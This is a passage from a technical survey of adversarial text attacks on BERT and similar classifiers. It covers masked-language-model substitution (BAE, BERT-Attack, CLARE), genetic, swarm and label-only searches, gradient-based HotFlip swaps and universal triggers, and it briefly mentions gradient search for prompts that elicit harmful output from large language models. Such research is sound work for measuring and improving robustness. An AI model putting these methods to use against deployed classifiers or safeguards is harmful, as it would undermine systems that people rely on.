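- BAE-R/I does one or the other at each word.
- BAE-R+I replaces the word and then inserts another beside it.

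The filters remove stop words and, for sentiment tasks, antonyms. A replacement must have the same part of speech as the original word, and the encodings of the old and new texts must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

Garg and Ramakrishnan attacked a BERT classifier on four sentiment datasets and measured its accuracy afterwards:

| Attack | Amazon | Yelp | IMDB | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
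| none | 96% | 95% | 85% | 85.3% |
| TextFooler | 30% | 27% | 32% | 30.7% |
| BAE-R | 36% | 31% | 46% | 44.1% |
| BAE-I | 20% | 25% | 31% | 32.1% |
| BAE-R/I | 11% | 16% | 22% | 20.3% |
| BAE-R+I | 14% | 12% | 16% | 19.2% |

The first three test sets contain only 100 texts each, averaging 10 to 18 words, so the IMDB column is not comparable with results on full-length reviews.

Against BERT, BAE-R did worse than TextFooler on all four datasets, so better-fitting candidates alone did not make the attack stronger. Against the two older types of network, BAE-R beat TextFooler in seven of eight comparisons. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that BERT is less vulnerable to words proposed by BERT because the victim and the proposing model began as the same network. Most of BAE's gain came from insertion. On MR, BAE-R/I succeeded and BAE-R failed on 24.3% of the test texts.

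One of the paper's examples is "This film offers many delights and surprises". TextFooler changed it to "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", and BAE-R changed it to "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". BAE-I added praise to produce "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", and the classifier still switched its prediction to negative.

Garg and Ramakrishnan do not give average perturbation rates, but they varied the share of words the attack could change on TREC, a set of short questions sorted by type. The classifiers were fairly robust with up to 20% of the words changed, and the attack stopped improving at 40 to 50%, or three or four words per question.

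They did not test news either, but Yoo and colleagues ran TextAttack's version of BAE on it. The attack succeeded on 64% of IMDB reviews, 61% of SST-2 reviews and only 14% of AG News items, leaving the news classifier's accuracy at 82%. TextFooler's success rate against the same news classifier was 81%. Part of that gap comes from the filters, since the similarity threshold was 0.94 for BAE and 0.84 for TextFooler. But BAE had the same threshold on IMDB, so the stricter filter alone can't explain its poor result on news.

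### BERT-Attack

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, leave the word visible. If an attack blanks "cat" in "I like the cat", then "dog" fits just as well. BERT-Attack therefore feeds BERT the intact text and reads off the K most probable tokens at each position, expecting the visible word to pull the predictions towards its own meaning. A single pass also supplies the candidates for every position at once. (Chiang and Lee describe BAE as leaving the word visible and BERT-Attack as blanking it, which is the reverse of what the two original papers say.)

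The attack uses blanks only when ranking words by importance, where they serve the same purpose as PWWS's "unknown" marker. It keeps a fixed percentage of the most important words, which limits how many it can change.

When the tokenizer has split a rare word into pieces, BERT makes a separate prediction for each piece. For a word of t pieces, BERT-Attack forms all Kᵗ combinations of the K predictions per piece and joins each combination into a word. A three-piece word has 1,000 combinations when K = 10 and 125,000 when K = 50. BERT-Attack then ranks the combinations by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, and keeps the best K. When Li, Ma and colleagues skipped the split words on Yelp, the attack left BERT's accuracy at 7.1% instead of 5.1%.

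The filters are lighter than BAE's. The attack removes stop words and, for sentiment tasks only, antonyms. It has no part-of-speech check and does not run a sentence encoder on each candidate, though a similarity threshold screens the resulting examples. The results against BERT, with TextFooler's in brackets, were as follows:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
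|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.6% | 5.1% (6.6%) | 4.1% (12.8%) | 273 (743) |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 11.4% (13.6%) | 4.4% (6.1%) | 454 (1,134) |
| AG News | 94.2% | 10.6% (12.5%) | 15.4% (22.0%) | 213 (357) |

The attack lowers accuracy only slightly more than TextFooler does, but it changes less of the text and sends fewer queries, and these gains are larger. Against a recurrent network on IMDB, it was weaker than TextFooler, leaving 10.2% accuracy rather than 0.3%, though it changed 2.7% of the words compared with TextFooler's 5.1%. The cap on changes may explain the weaker result.

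A replacement word that fits the context can still make poor English. In one IMDB review, BERT-Attack changed "i highly recommend it" to "i inordinately recommend it", and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative.

### CLARE

*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes CLARE, which uses a small version of RoBERTa to fill blanks in a text. CLARE has three actions. Replace changes one word. Insert adds one, as when "I recommend" becomes "I highly recommend". Merge replaces two neighbouring words with a single blank, so "New York" might become "Seattle", or just "York", which amounts to deleting a word. CLARE merges only noun phrases, to keep the output more grammatical.

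For every action the candidate set is

Z = { z : p_MLM(z | x̃) > k and sim(x, x̃_z) > ℓ }

where x is the original text, x̃_z is the text with z in the blank, and sim compares sentence encodings in a window of 15 words around the change. CLARE then picks the z in Z that minimises p_f(y | x̃_z), the victim's probability for the correct class y. Raising k makes the output more fluent and raising ℓ keeps it closer to the original, but either can lower the success rate. A probability threshold also behaves differently from a top-50 list. Where only three words fit the gap, it lets through three.

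Like PWWS, CLARE tests possible changes before ordering them. It finds the best replacement, insertion and merge at every position of the original text, keeps the best of the three at each position, and sorts these by how much they lower the classifier's score for the correct class. It applies them in that order until the label changes or it reaches a limit. CLARE allows only one change per position, which prevents chains such as "New York" becoming "Seattle" and then "Boston".

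Li, Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on BERT classifiers, with up to 1,000 test texts per dataset. They measured fluency by the perplexity under GPT-2, a language model that predicts each word from the words before it. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

A lower value means more predictable text. The last column counts the grammatical errors that the attack added, according to an automatic checker.

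| Dataset (perplexity of originals) | Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | Added errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (51.5) | TextFooler | 77.0% | 16.6% | 163.3 | 1.23 |
| | BERT-Attack | 71.8% | 10.7% | 90.8 | 0.27 |
| | CLARE | 79.7% | 10.3% | 83.5 | 0.25 |
| AG News (62.8) | TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331.3 | 1.43 |
| | BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 90.6 | 0.25 |
| | CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.17 |
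| SST-2 (99.5) | TextFooler | 89.8% | 14.9% | 227.7 | 0.53 |
| | BERT-Attack | 87.8% | 8.1% | 142.9 | 0.03 |
| | CLARE | 97.8% | 7.5% | 137.4 | 0.01 |

BERT-Attack's 63.4% success rate on news is well below the 89% implied by the accuracies in its own paper. In this comparison, every attack had to apply CLARE's similarity test to each candidate, which BERT-Attack normally doesn't do, and the texts had at most 100 words. The classifiers also differed, because Li, Zhang and colleagues kept the punctuation after finding that removing it made the classifier easier to fool.

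CLARE's lead is largest on news, and nouns probably explain much of it. On AG News, 64% of its replacements were nouns, which often have no listed synonym. TextFooler could not replace "cybersecurity" because the word is missing from its vocabulary, while CLARE's candidates included "surveillance" and "encryption". Because CLARE isn't limited to listed synonyms, it can also alter facts. In a baseball report with the dateline Los Angeles, it replaced the city with "Milwaukee", which made the location wrong. The classifier then moved the story from sports to world news, although the correct topic was still sports.

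On AG News, CLARE succeeded on 79.1% of texts using insertion, replacement and merging together, compared with 68.1% using insertion alone, 66.7% using replacement alone and 47.2% using merging alone. Without the condition on p_MLM, success rose to 95.7%, but perplexity nearly doubled to 162.8 and added errors rose from 0.17 to 0.71 per text.

When CLARE used BERT instead of RoBERTa to fill its blanks, its success rate against BERT was almost unchanged at 78.4%, but it altered 8.3% of the words instead of 6.1%. Li, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a model is harder to attack with its own information. If so, the main effect seems to be that the attack has to change more words, and BAE-R's lower success rates against BERT probably have another cause.

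### Words that fit and reverse the meaning

A masked language model, like an ordinary word embedding, has trouble telling antonyms from synonyms because it learns from context, and "the film was good" and "the film was bad" are equally natural sentences. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks*, point out that if "love" is masked in "I love this movie", the model may predict "hate" and "dislike" with high probability.

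Chiang and Lee counted the antonyms and synonyms among BERT's top 30 candidates for words that TextFooler had changed in AG News items. When the word was blanked, each list had 0.06 antonyms on average, or one for about every 17 words. When the word was visible, as in BERT-Attack, the average was 0.09. Synonyms in the right sense also became more common, rising from 0.08 to 0.14 per list. Counter-fitted embeddings produced no antonyms. Antonyms may well be a bigger problem in reviews than in news, because adjectives of praise and blame usually have opposites, unlike most nouns.

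Antonyms matter even if the language model rarely proposes them, because the search selects for them. When no candidate flips the label, the attack keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's score for the correct class. In a positive review, "bad" will usually lower that score more than any synonym of "good". If an antonym is the only candidate that flips the label, the attack uses it and records a success.

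The part-of-speech filter doesn't catch this, since both words are adjectives. Sentence similarity, the more obvious safeguard, barely changes. Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had changed in news items and replaced between one and ten of them with antonyms, synonyms or random words. The similarity scores for antonyms stayed close to those for synonyms. Even random common words left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or higher, while attacks often set their threshold around 0.85 or lower. Chiang and Lee attribute this to the encoders' training, which seldom involves telling apart sentences that share most of their words. Comparing whole texts instead of a short window raised the scores further.

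Garg and Ramakrishnan encountered the same weakness. BAE-R+I had higher average similarity scores than BAE-R, but human readers found its texts less natural and identified the original sentiment less often.

The filter that does catch antonyms compares only the original word and its replacement, without the surrounding text. BAE and BERT-Attack both use counter-fitted embeddings to discard antonyms in sentiment tasks. In Chiang and Lee's test, word similarity in such an embedding separated antonyms from right-sense synonyms with a score of 0.980, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For wrong-sense synonyms, the score was only 0.627. The first score is somewhat inflated because the test's antonyms came from WordNet, which also supplied many of the pairs that counter-fitting pushes apart. Li, Ma and colleagues concede that antonyms sometimes remain among BERT-Attack's candidates.

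A word can also reverse a sentence without being an antonym of the one it replaces. A positive Yelp review says that the server was new "but that did not impact our service at all". CLARE changed "impact" to "enhance", which turned a reassurance into something close to a complaint. CLARE doesn't check for antonyms in any case, and restricts its candidates only by probability and similarity thresholds.

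To get closer synonyms, Maheshwary and colleagues let BERT use the original word as well as the context when it proposes replacements. BERT's original training included pairs of sentences, so they give it the intact text as the first of a pair and the blanked text as the second. They then filter the candidates with counter-fitted word vectors and apply a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.8. Against a BERT classifier on IMDB, the attack cut accuracy to 9.5% and changed 4.2% of the words, both below TextFooler's figures. On MR it cut accuracy to 10.7%, barely lower than TextFooler did. They say that some candidates are still not synonyms.

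The antonym filter is off for topic classification, which is reasonable if only the label matters. If the attack changes "shares fell" to "shares rose", the report is still business news, but it is no longer true.

### Fluency and cost

Human raters preferred the new attacks' English to TextFooler's. On one of Garg and Ramakrishnan's datasets, readers scored naturalness from 1 to 5 and gave the originals 4.26, BAE-R 3.91 and TextFooler 3.17. When Li, Zhang and colleagues had raters compare pairs of news items, the raters chose CLARE's version as more fluent 42.5% of the time and TextFooler's 8.9%, and were neutral on the rest. CLARE is still known for its fluency. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) contrasts CLARE with the older trigger attacks, which flip a review's label by prepending a meaningless string such as "zoning tapping fiennes".

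An attacker could instead keep the synonym list and use a language model to screen it. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried this by adding a GPT-2 filter to TextFooler. On AG News, the filter lowered perplexity from 331.3 to 144.6, but it also lowered the success rate from 56.1% to 23.1%. A filter can only discard candidates, and a synonym list often contains few words that fit the sentence.

In Yoo and colleagues' tests on Yelp, a detector that flags texts with high perplexity had an AUROC of 0.766 against TextFooler and 0.652 against BAE. A detector that looks for rare words scored 0.870 and 0.703. TF-adjusted, the strict variant of TextFooler, also takes its words from a synonym embedding but filters them more tightly. The perplexity detector scored 0.631 against it, close to its score against BAE, but the rare-word detector still reached 0.823. Tight filters may therefore be enough to lower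 perplexity, whereas avoiding rare words seems to depend on where the candidates come from.

Roth and colleagues note that a language model takes up memory and proposes words more slowly, and that an attacker can't store its candidates for reuse because they depend on the surrounding text. They judge that the better quality outweighs these drawbacks in most cases. The attack as a whole isn't necessarily slower. On IMDB, BERT-Attack took 16.0 seconds per review and TextFooler took 42.4, because BERT-Attack gets its candidates in one pass and doesn't encode the sentence again for each one.

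CLARE uses more queries than BERT-Attack because it tests every candidate at every position before making its first change. If 20 candidates remained for each action at each position, replacement and insertion alone would take 1,840 queries on a 46-word news item, the average length in CLARE's AG News test. BERT-Attack averaged 213 queries on news in its own experiments.

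## Searching with scores, with labels alone or with gradients

TextFooler and PWWS change one word at a time and keep every change they make. This takes relatively few queries, but it tests only a tiny fraction of the possible versions of a text. A review with 20 changeable words and 10 substitutes for each has 11²⁰ versions, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰. At 1,000 queries a second, an attacker would need 21 billion years to try them all.

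How well an attacker can choose among these versions depends on whether the classifier returns class probabilities or only a label, and on whether the attacker can compute gradients.

### How much a wider search costs

An attacker who can see class probabilities can choose between a narrow search and a wider one. The search that uses the fewest queries ranks the words only once. For the 20-word review, it takes 20 queries to rank the words and at most 200 to try substitutes.

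A plain greedy search uses no ranking and tries all 200 single swaps, keeps the best, then tries all 190 swaps at the remaining 19 words, and so on. If it has to change every word, it uses 2,100 queries. A beam search works the same way but keeps several texts after each round. With a beam of eight, it uses at most 15,400 queries.

The gap widens for longer texts. According to *Searching for a Search Method*, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of words when the search uses a ranking, and with the square of the number of words in greedy and beam search. For 200 changeable words, a search with a ranking needs at most 2,200 queries, while plain greedy search needs up to 201,000. Most attacks stop well before these limits because the label changes first.

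### Genetic search

A greedy search cannot undo an early swap that turns out to be a poor choice. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by using a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, to work on 60 altered texts at once.

The basic step, called Perturb, changes one word. It picks the word at random, favouring words with many near neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding. It takes the word's eight nearest neighbours, drops any that are too far away, and uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the context. It then queries the classifier with each and chooses the one that most raises the probability of the wrong class.

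The attack applies Perturb to the original text 60 times to create the first population. Each generation then goes as follows:

1. The attack scores every text by the probability the classifier gives the wrong class. If any text already has the wrong label, the attack stops.
2. It carries the best text over unchanged.
3. It fills the other 59 places with children. For each child it draws two parents, with higher-scoring texts more likely to be chosen, and takes the word at each position from either parent with equal probability. This is called crossover.
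4. It applies Perturb to each child, which is the mutation.

If one parent is "A quaint film with superb acting" and the other is "A charming film with superb playing", one child in four will be "A quaint film with superb playing", which combines both changes. Another one in four will be the original review, "A charming film with superb acting", so the search can also undo changes. The search runs for at most 20 generations, and a full run with four candidates per mutation takes about 5,000 queries.

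Alzantot and colleagues attacked a recurrent network trained on IMDB, using reviews of up to 100 words. The attack could change at most 20% of the words in each review. It succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. In one review, it changed "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors" to "horrific acting, horrific plot, and horrifying choice of actors". Together with two other swaps, "regarded" for "considered" and "youngsters" for "kids", this changed the network's label from negative with 78.0% confidence to positive with 59.8% confidence.

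For comparison, they applied Perturb greedily, without a population. This attack succeeded on only 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words. But Perturb picks the words to replace at random, so the baseline was weaker than TextFooler's greedy search, which ranks the words first.

### Particle swarm search and sememes

Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, changed both the search and the source of substitutes.

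The substitutes come from HowNet, a database that describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 sememes, the smallest units of meaning. One word can replace another if they share a part of speech and a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. For IMDB, this gives 13.9 substitutes per word, compared with 3.6 from WordNet.

HowNet's extra substitutes are looser in meaning. WordNet has no synonym for "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish", whereas HowNet offers "cake", "cheese", "ham", "popcorn" and dozens more. Zang and colleagues consider many of these appropriate. All are foods, but few mean "pie". Swapping one for another shouldn't affect whether a review is positive, but it can change the event described.

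The search is a particle swarm optimisation, a method inspired by flocking birds. Each of the 60 particles is an altered text. The algorithm records the best version each particle has reached and the best version reached by any particle in the swarm. In each round, a particle may copy words from its own best version and then from the swarm's best. The search favours the particle's own best in early rounds, which spreads the search out, and the swarm's best in later rounds.

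Each word position d has a velocity v_d, which determines how likely the particle is to copy the word there. If x_d is the current word, p_d the word in the particle's own best version and g_d the word in the swarm's best, the update is

v_d ← ω v_d + (1 − ω) × [I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)]

I is 1 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ. The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the run, so past velocities gradually matter less. The probability of copying is the sigmoid of the velocity, 1 / (1 + exp(−v_d)).

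The signs in this formula look reversed. If the current word differs from both best versions, the velocity drifts towards −2, and the particle has only a 12% chance of copying the better word. If the current word already matches both, the chance is 88%, but copying then changes nothing. Since Zang and colleagues want the particles to gather around the best texts, the working version of the attack probably uses the opposite signs.

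After moving, a particle may also mutate by replacing one random word. The probability of mutation is 1 minus twice the share of words already changed, so heavily altered texts rarely mutate.

Zang and colleagues tested several combinations of substitutes and searches on BERT, which makes it possible to separate the two effects:

| Substitutes | Search | IMDB success | SST-2 success |
|---|---|---|---|
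| WordNet | greedy, as in PWWS | 73.0% | 64.6% |
| WordNet | genetic | 92.9% | 78.4% |
| WordNet | swarm | 96.2% | 80.9% |
| HowNet | greedy, as in PWWS | 80.5% | 74.8% |
| HowNet | swarm | 98.7% | 91.2% |

On IMDB, replacing greedy search with swarm search raised the success rate by 23 points, and HowNet then added fewer than three. On the much shorter SST-2 reviews, swarm search added 16 points and HowNet another 10. The number of substitutes per word probably matters more in a short review because there are fewer words to change. The table omits HowNet with genetic search because its six published figures are identical to those for another combination, which suggests a copying error.

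Other attacks have since used particle swarm optimization. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) uses it to choose among words linked to the original by chains of association.

### The same constraints, different searches

In the comparison that held TextFooler's constraints fixed, genetic search had a success rate of about 95% and greedy search 91%. Morris and colleagues repeated the test with the much stricter constraints of TF-adjusted. Genetic search then succeeded on 12.0% of the reviews, using an average of 4,432 queries, and greedy search succeeded on 10.6%, using an average of 27.

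Changing the search therefore made a difference of one to four points, compared with more than 80 for changing the constraints. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for the genetic attack. Morris and colleagues conclude that TextFooler's looser constraints explain its higher rate, since its search was the weaker of the two.

*Searching for a Search Method* compares more searches and sets every similarity threshold at 0.9. These are its results for BERT with substitutes from HowNet. The query counts are averages over successful attacks, and the share of words changed covers only texts where every search succeeded.

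| Search | Yelp success | Yelp queries | Yelp words changed | MR success | MR queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random order | 72.3% | 279 | 7.5% | 48.8% | 49 |
| deletion ranking | 91.9% | 364 | 5.1% | 53.6% | 59 |
| plain greedy | 93.2% | 3,668 | 2.5% | 78.6% | 214 |
| beam of eight | 95.6% | 19,810 | 2.4% | 81.2% | 632 |
| genetic | 89.3% | 11,015 | 4.2% | 80.0% | 1,670 |
| swarm | 96.6% | 62,346 | 6.1% | 82.4% | 2,039 |

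On the long Yelp reviews, deletion ranking used less than 1% as many queries as the swarm and came within five points of it. On the one-sentence MR reviews, it fell 29 points short. A crude ranking may be enough for long reviews because they offer many other words to try if one swap fails. The paper recommends beam search for texts of a sentence or two and a ranking for anything longer than a few sentences. If the number of queries doesn't matter, it recommends beam search or the swarm.

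The swarm had a higher success rate, but it also changed more than twice as many words as beam search, which lowered the quality of its output. The genetic algorithm performed worse than its reputation suggests. It used more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 experiments and had a higher success rate in only one of the 15.

Ranking has an even greater advantage when queries are limited. The paper measured success with limits of up to 20,000 queries per text on Yelp and 3,000 on MR. On both datasets, ranking methods did well with few queries, greedy and beam search overtook them with more, and the genetic algorithm and the swarm lagged behind. At the lowest limits, changing words in random order beat deletion ranking, which uses one query per word before it changes anything.

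The paper also suggests that greedy search does so well because the problem may be approximately submodular for classifiers like BERT, meaning that each extra swap adds less when other swaps are already in place. Swaps would then seldom depend on one another to work, so searching for clever combinations would gain little.

The choice of substitutes mattered more than the choice of search method. On Yelp, particle swarm search succeeded on 47.2% of reviews when the substitutes were neighbours in a word embedding, 74.9% with WordNet and 96.6% with HowNet.

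### An evolutionary attack from 2026

Genetic search is still in use. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents an attack called GAversary, which stores each member of the population as a list of replacements instead of a full text. Mutation works much like it does in the 2018 attack, except that GAversary hides the chosen word and searches a word embedding for words that fit the four words on either side.

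Singh and colleagues compared it with BAE and with A2T, a 2021 attack that ranks words by gradient. The victim classifiers were again BERT and two older types of network. These are the results for BERT:

| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (84.2% before) | BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 |
| | A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 |
| | GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 |
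| AG News (95.1% before) | BAE | 81.6% | 7.3% | 123 |
| | A2T | 82.9% | 7.7% | 27 |
| | GAversary | 73.2% | 12.3% | 218 |

These figures don't show that evolution is the better search, because BAE has part-of-speech and similarity constraints and GAversary has neither. GAversary can therefore use words that BAE must reject. Its output includes "per screen" for "the screen" and "to describes" for "to portray". It also changes names, for example replacing Melbourne with other Australian cities.

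The low query counts also suggest that many of the successes may have come from the first few rounds of random changes. The paper gives the population size as 60 in one place and 20 in another. If it was 60, scoring the first population would take 60 of the 133 queries, leaving room for very little evolution.

### Searching with labels alone

All these searches need class probabilities. *TextDecepter* (2020) points out that a service can easily hide them, which leaves the attacker without a simple way to find the important words.

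Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, solve this by working backwards. Their attack first damages the text enough to flip the label and then repairs as much of the damage as it can. With F for the classifier, X for the original text and X* for the altered one, it looks for the X* that

maximises Sim(X, X*), subject to F(X*) ≠ F(X)

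The attacker can compute the similarity without the classifier, so the label only has to answer whether a text is still misclassified.

The attack begins by replacing random words with random synonyms, one at a time, until the label changes or it has replaced 30% of the words. A word's synonyms are its 50 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding, excluding those with a different part of speech. In a 20-word review, the attack can replace up to six words. Suppose the label changes after five.

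Next, the attack tests which of the five replacements it needs by restoring each original word in turn while leaving the other four replacements in place. Suppose three of these five texts still get the wrong label. The attack then permanently restores those three words one by one, starting with the one that brought the text closest to the original. If restoring the third word brings back the correct label, the attack undoes that step. Three replacements remain, and the attack has used 13 queries.

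A genetic algorithm then improves the remaining replacements. A mutation restores the original word if the classifier's label stays wrong. Otherwise, it tries every synonym of the word and keeps the one that makes the text most similar to the original while the label stays wrong. Crossover mixes words from two parent texts, and the attack discards any resulting texts that the classifier labels correctly. This continues for up to 100 rounds.

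Alzantot and colleagues used the same kind of algorithm to reach a wrong label. In the label-only attack, every text in the population is already misclassified, and the fitness score is similarity to the original. An attacker who runs out of queries therefore still has a misclassified text. Extra queries improve the text's quality, whereas in a score-based attack they mainly raise the chance of success.

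The procedure has two weaknesses. A single mutation can take 51 queries, one to restore the word and 50 to test synonyms. The genetic algorithm also only alters positions that still differ from the original text after the repair. If the random start chose awkward words to replace, the attack can find better synonyms for them but cannot replace other words in the text instead.

Maheshwary and colleagues report that their attack succeeds more often and changes fewer words than earlier attacks, across five classifiers and seven datasets. This is surprising because their attack has less information. Its looser constraints may partly explain the result, since it maximises similarity without requiring a minimum, while TextFooler rejects any candidate below its similarity threshold.

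Later attacks aim to use fewer queries and produce better text. TextHoaxer (2022) is designed for a fixed query budget. It improves a single altered text instead of a whole population, and it treats the changes as movements in a space of word vectors. To improve quality, HQA-Attack (2023) restores as many original words as possible, then looks for closer synonyms for the rest without testing every synonym each time. *OASIS* (2026) continues work on this setting and cites both.

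*Q-FAKER* (2025) attacks a classifier without querying it, so the attacker doesn't see even the labels it outputs. The attacker also doesn't have the classifier's training data. The attack uses a substitute model to produce one altered text, then tries that text once on the classifier. Texts made to fool one model often fail to fool another. When Zang and colleagues gave BERT the texts that their swarm search had made to fool a recurrent network, BERT labelled 75.8% of the IMDB reviews and 64.7% of the SST-2 reviews correctly.

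### Estimating a swap from the gradient

An attacker who can read the classifier's parameters needs far fewer trials. HotFlip, originally a method for swapping characters, uses the gradient to estimate the effect of a swap.

Let ℓ be the classifier's loss, which measures its error and rises as the correct class becomes less probable. Words are discrete, so the loss has no gradient with respect to a word, but it does have one with respect to the word's vector. Write e_a for the vector of the current token a at position i, and ∇ℓ for the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector. If the vector moves by a small amount δ, the first-order Taylor approximation gives

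ℓ(e_a + δ) ≈ ℓ(e_a) + δ · ∇ℓ

Swapping token a for token b moves the vector by δ = e_b − e_a, so the estimated change in the loss is

Δℓ ≈ (e_b − e_a) · ∇ℓ

One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient at every position. Estimating the effect of swapping one token for another then takes only a subtraction and a dot product. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the attacker can estimate the effects of all 610,420 possible single swaps in a 20-token text without running the classifier again.

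This example uses invented vectors of two numbers instead of 768. The current word is "charming", with the vector (1.0, 0.2), and the gradient at its position is (−0.08, 0.05).

| Replacement | Vector | Difference from "charming" | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| quaint | (0.7, 0.4) | (−0.3, 0.2) | 0.034 |
| dreadful | (−0.9, 0.3) | (−1.9, 0.1) | 0.157 |
| zoning | (−1.2, 2.0) | (−2.2, 1.8) | 0.266 |

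HotFlip without constraints would choose "zoning", which is meaningless here, and its second choice would be an antonym.

According to Roth and colleagues, the estimate assumes that the loss is close to linear near the current text and that the rest of the text stays fixed. They think that neither assumption usually holds, but that the search tends to succeed anyway.

The first-order estimate of how much a swap raises the loss can be far too low. Suppose the correct class is positive and its score exceeds the score for negative by 3, which gives it a probability p of 95%. The loss is −log p. A swap that makes the two scores equal raises the loss by 0.64, but the first-order estimate is only 0.14, because the loss curve is nearly flat where the classifier is confident. This does little harm if the attacker only wants to know which swap is best, since the estimates may all be too low together.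 But the attacker has to run the classifier to find out whether a swap works.

Some attacks therefore combine the two approaches. Roth and colleagues describe an attack on translation systems that uses the gradient to shortlist swaps and then measures the true loss for each.

Gradients are less useful for deciding which words to change. *Searching for a Search Method* also ranked words by the size of their gradient. In 12 of 15 experiments, ranking by deletion or by the "unknown" marker did at least as well. Gradient ranking used fewer queries. On Yelp with HowNet substitutes, it used 189 queries against BERT, about half as many as deletion ranking, but its success rate was 77.6%, compared with 91.9% for deletion ranking.

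### Optimising a distribution over texts

HotFlip estimates each swap separately. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that adjusts all positions at once. The attack optimises a probability distribution over texts instead of a single altered text.

For each position i, the attack stores a number θ_ij for every token j in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these numbers into the probability of placing each token there. To make the classifier err, the attacker needs to know how a small change in θ affects the loss. When tokens are drawn at random, the loss doesn't change smoothly with θ, because a slight change in θ usually gives the same token and occasionally a completely different one.

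The Gumbel-softmax gets round this by replacing the random choice with a smooth blend. It gives token j the weight

w_ij = exp((θ_ij + g_ij) / T) / Σ_k exp((θ_ik + g_ik) / T)

Each g is random noise, calculated as −log(−log u), with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Choosing the token with the largest θ + g is equivalent to sampling from the softmax probabilities. The formula gives every token a weight instead of choosing one. A low temperature T puts almost all the weight on one token, while a high T spreads it over many.

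The classifier then receives the weighted average of the token vectors at each position. This average doesn't correspond to a real word, but it changes smoothly with θ, so the attacker can compute gradients and improve all positions together. The attack also adds two penalties to its objective, one for text to which a language model assigns low probability and one for text that differs in meaning from the original. Both penalties must be differentiable, so the attack can't use yes-or-no tests such as a part-of-speech check.

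After optimising θ, the attacker draws ordinary texts from the distribution and keeps those that fool the classifier. This may take several draws, because a blend can fool the classifier even when a text drawn from it does not. The attacker can also submit the drawn texts to another classifier without knowing its gradients.

### One trigger for every text

All of these methods need a new search for each text. The universal triggers of Wallace and colleagues (2019) need only one, because the attacker puts the same words in front of every text, as *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* explains.

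The search uses the HotFlip estimate, averaged over many texts. Suppose the attacker wants positive reviews labelled negative. The attack puts a few placeholder tokens in front of a batch of positive reviews and computes the loss for the label "negative" on each. For every trigger position, it averages the gradients over the batch and looks for the token b that makes

(e_b − e_a) · (average gradient)

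as low as possible, since a lower loss makes "negative" more probable. It updates the trigger, takes another batch, and repeats until the trigger stops improving. "Zoning tapping fiennes" is the result of such a search.

The search takes a lot of computation, but the attacker can then use the trigger on new texts without further queries, and can share it with people who have no access to the classifier. Because the trigger has to work in front of very different reviews, it cannot fit the context of any of them.

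### Why the chosen tokens read badly

The gradient shows how a swap would affect the classifier but contains no information about grammar or meaning. Many tokens in the vocabulary would raise the loss, including antonyms, rare names and word fragments.

The estimate also favours tokens far from the original, because the dot product grows with the length of e_b − e_a. In the example, "zoning" scores higher than a close synonym. A linear approximation is least reliable over long distances, so the swaps with the highest estimates may produce the worst English and be the least certain to work.

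Limiting the candidate words avoids much of this. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack* uses gradients but takes its replacement words from WordNet. It picks the most salient word and finds the point nearest the text's vector where the classifier's decision would change. It then chooses the synonym that moves the vector furthest toward that point. In one news item, replacing "killer" with "slayer" lowered the probability of the correct topic from 98.2% to 1.6%.

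Against a recurrent network, this attack succeeded on 99.1% of IMDB reviews and changed 3.0% of the words, while PWWS succeeded on 84.1% and changed 3.8%. On AG News, this attack succeeded on 87.1% of articles and PWWS on 79.9%. White-box access can thus raise the success rate without introducing nonsense words, though the synonyms still have WordNet's usual faults.

Some attacks don't require the text to read well. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (2023) uses gradient-guided swaps to find prompts that make large language models produce harmful output. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) applies HotFlip-style swaps to models that score texts, including search systems and the reward models used to train language models. The search keeps 16 texts at a time, tries 16 variants of each and continues for up to 512 steps. Tamber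 and colleagues found that smaller search budgets can make a model look more robust than it is.

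## Changing characters

Most of the attacks described so far exchange one word for another. An attacker can also misspell the original word, because people read past small misspellings with little effort. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) note in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* that swapped letters slowed readers by only about 11% in one experiment. A classifier, however, may process the misspelled word as a completely different input.

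### How a typo hides a word

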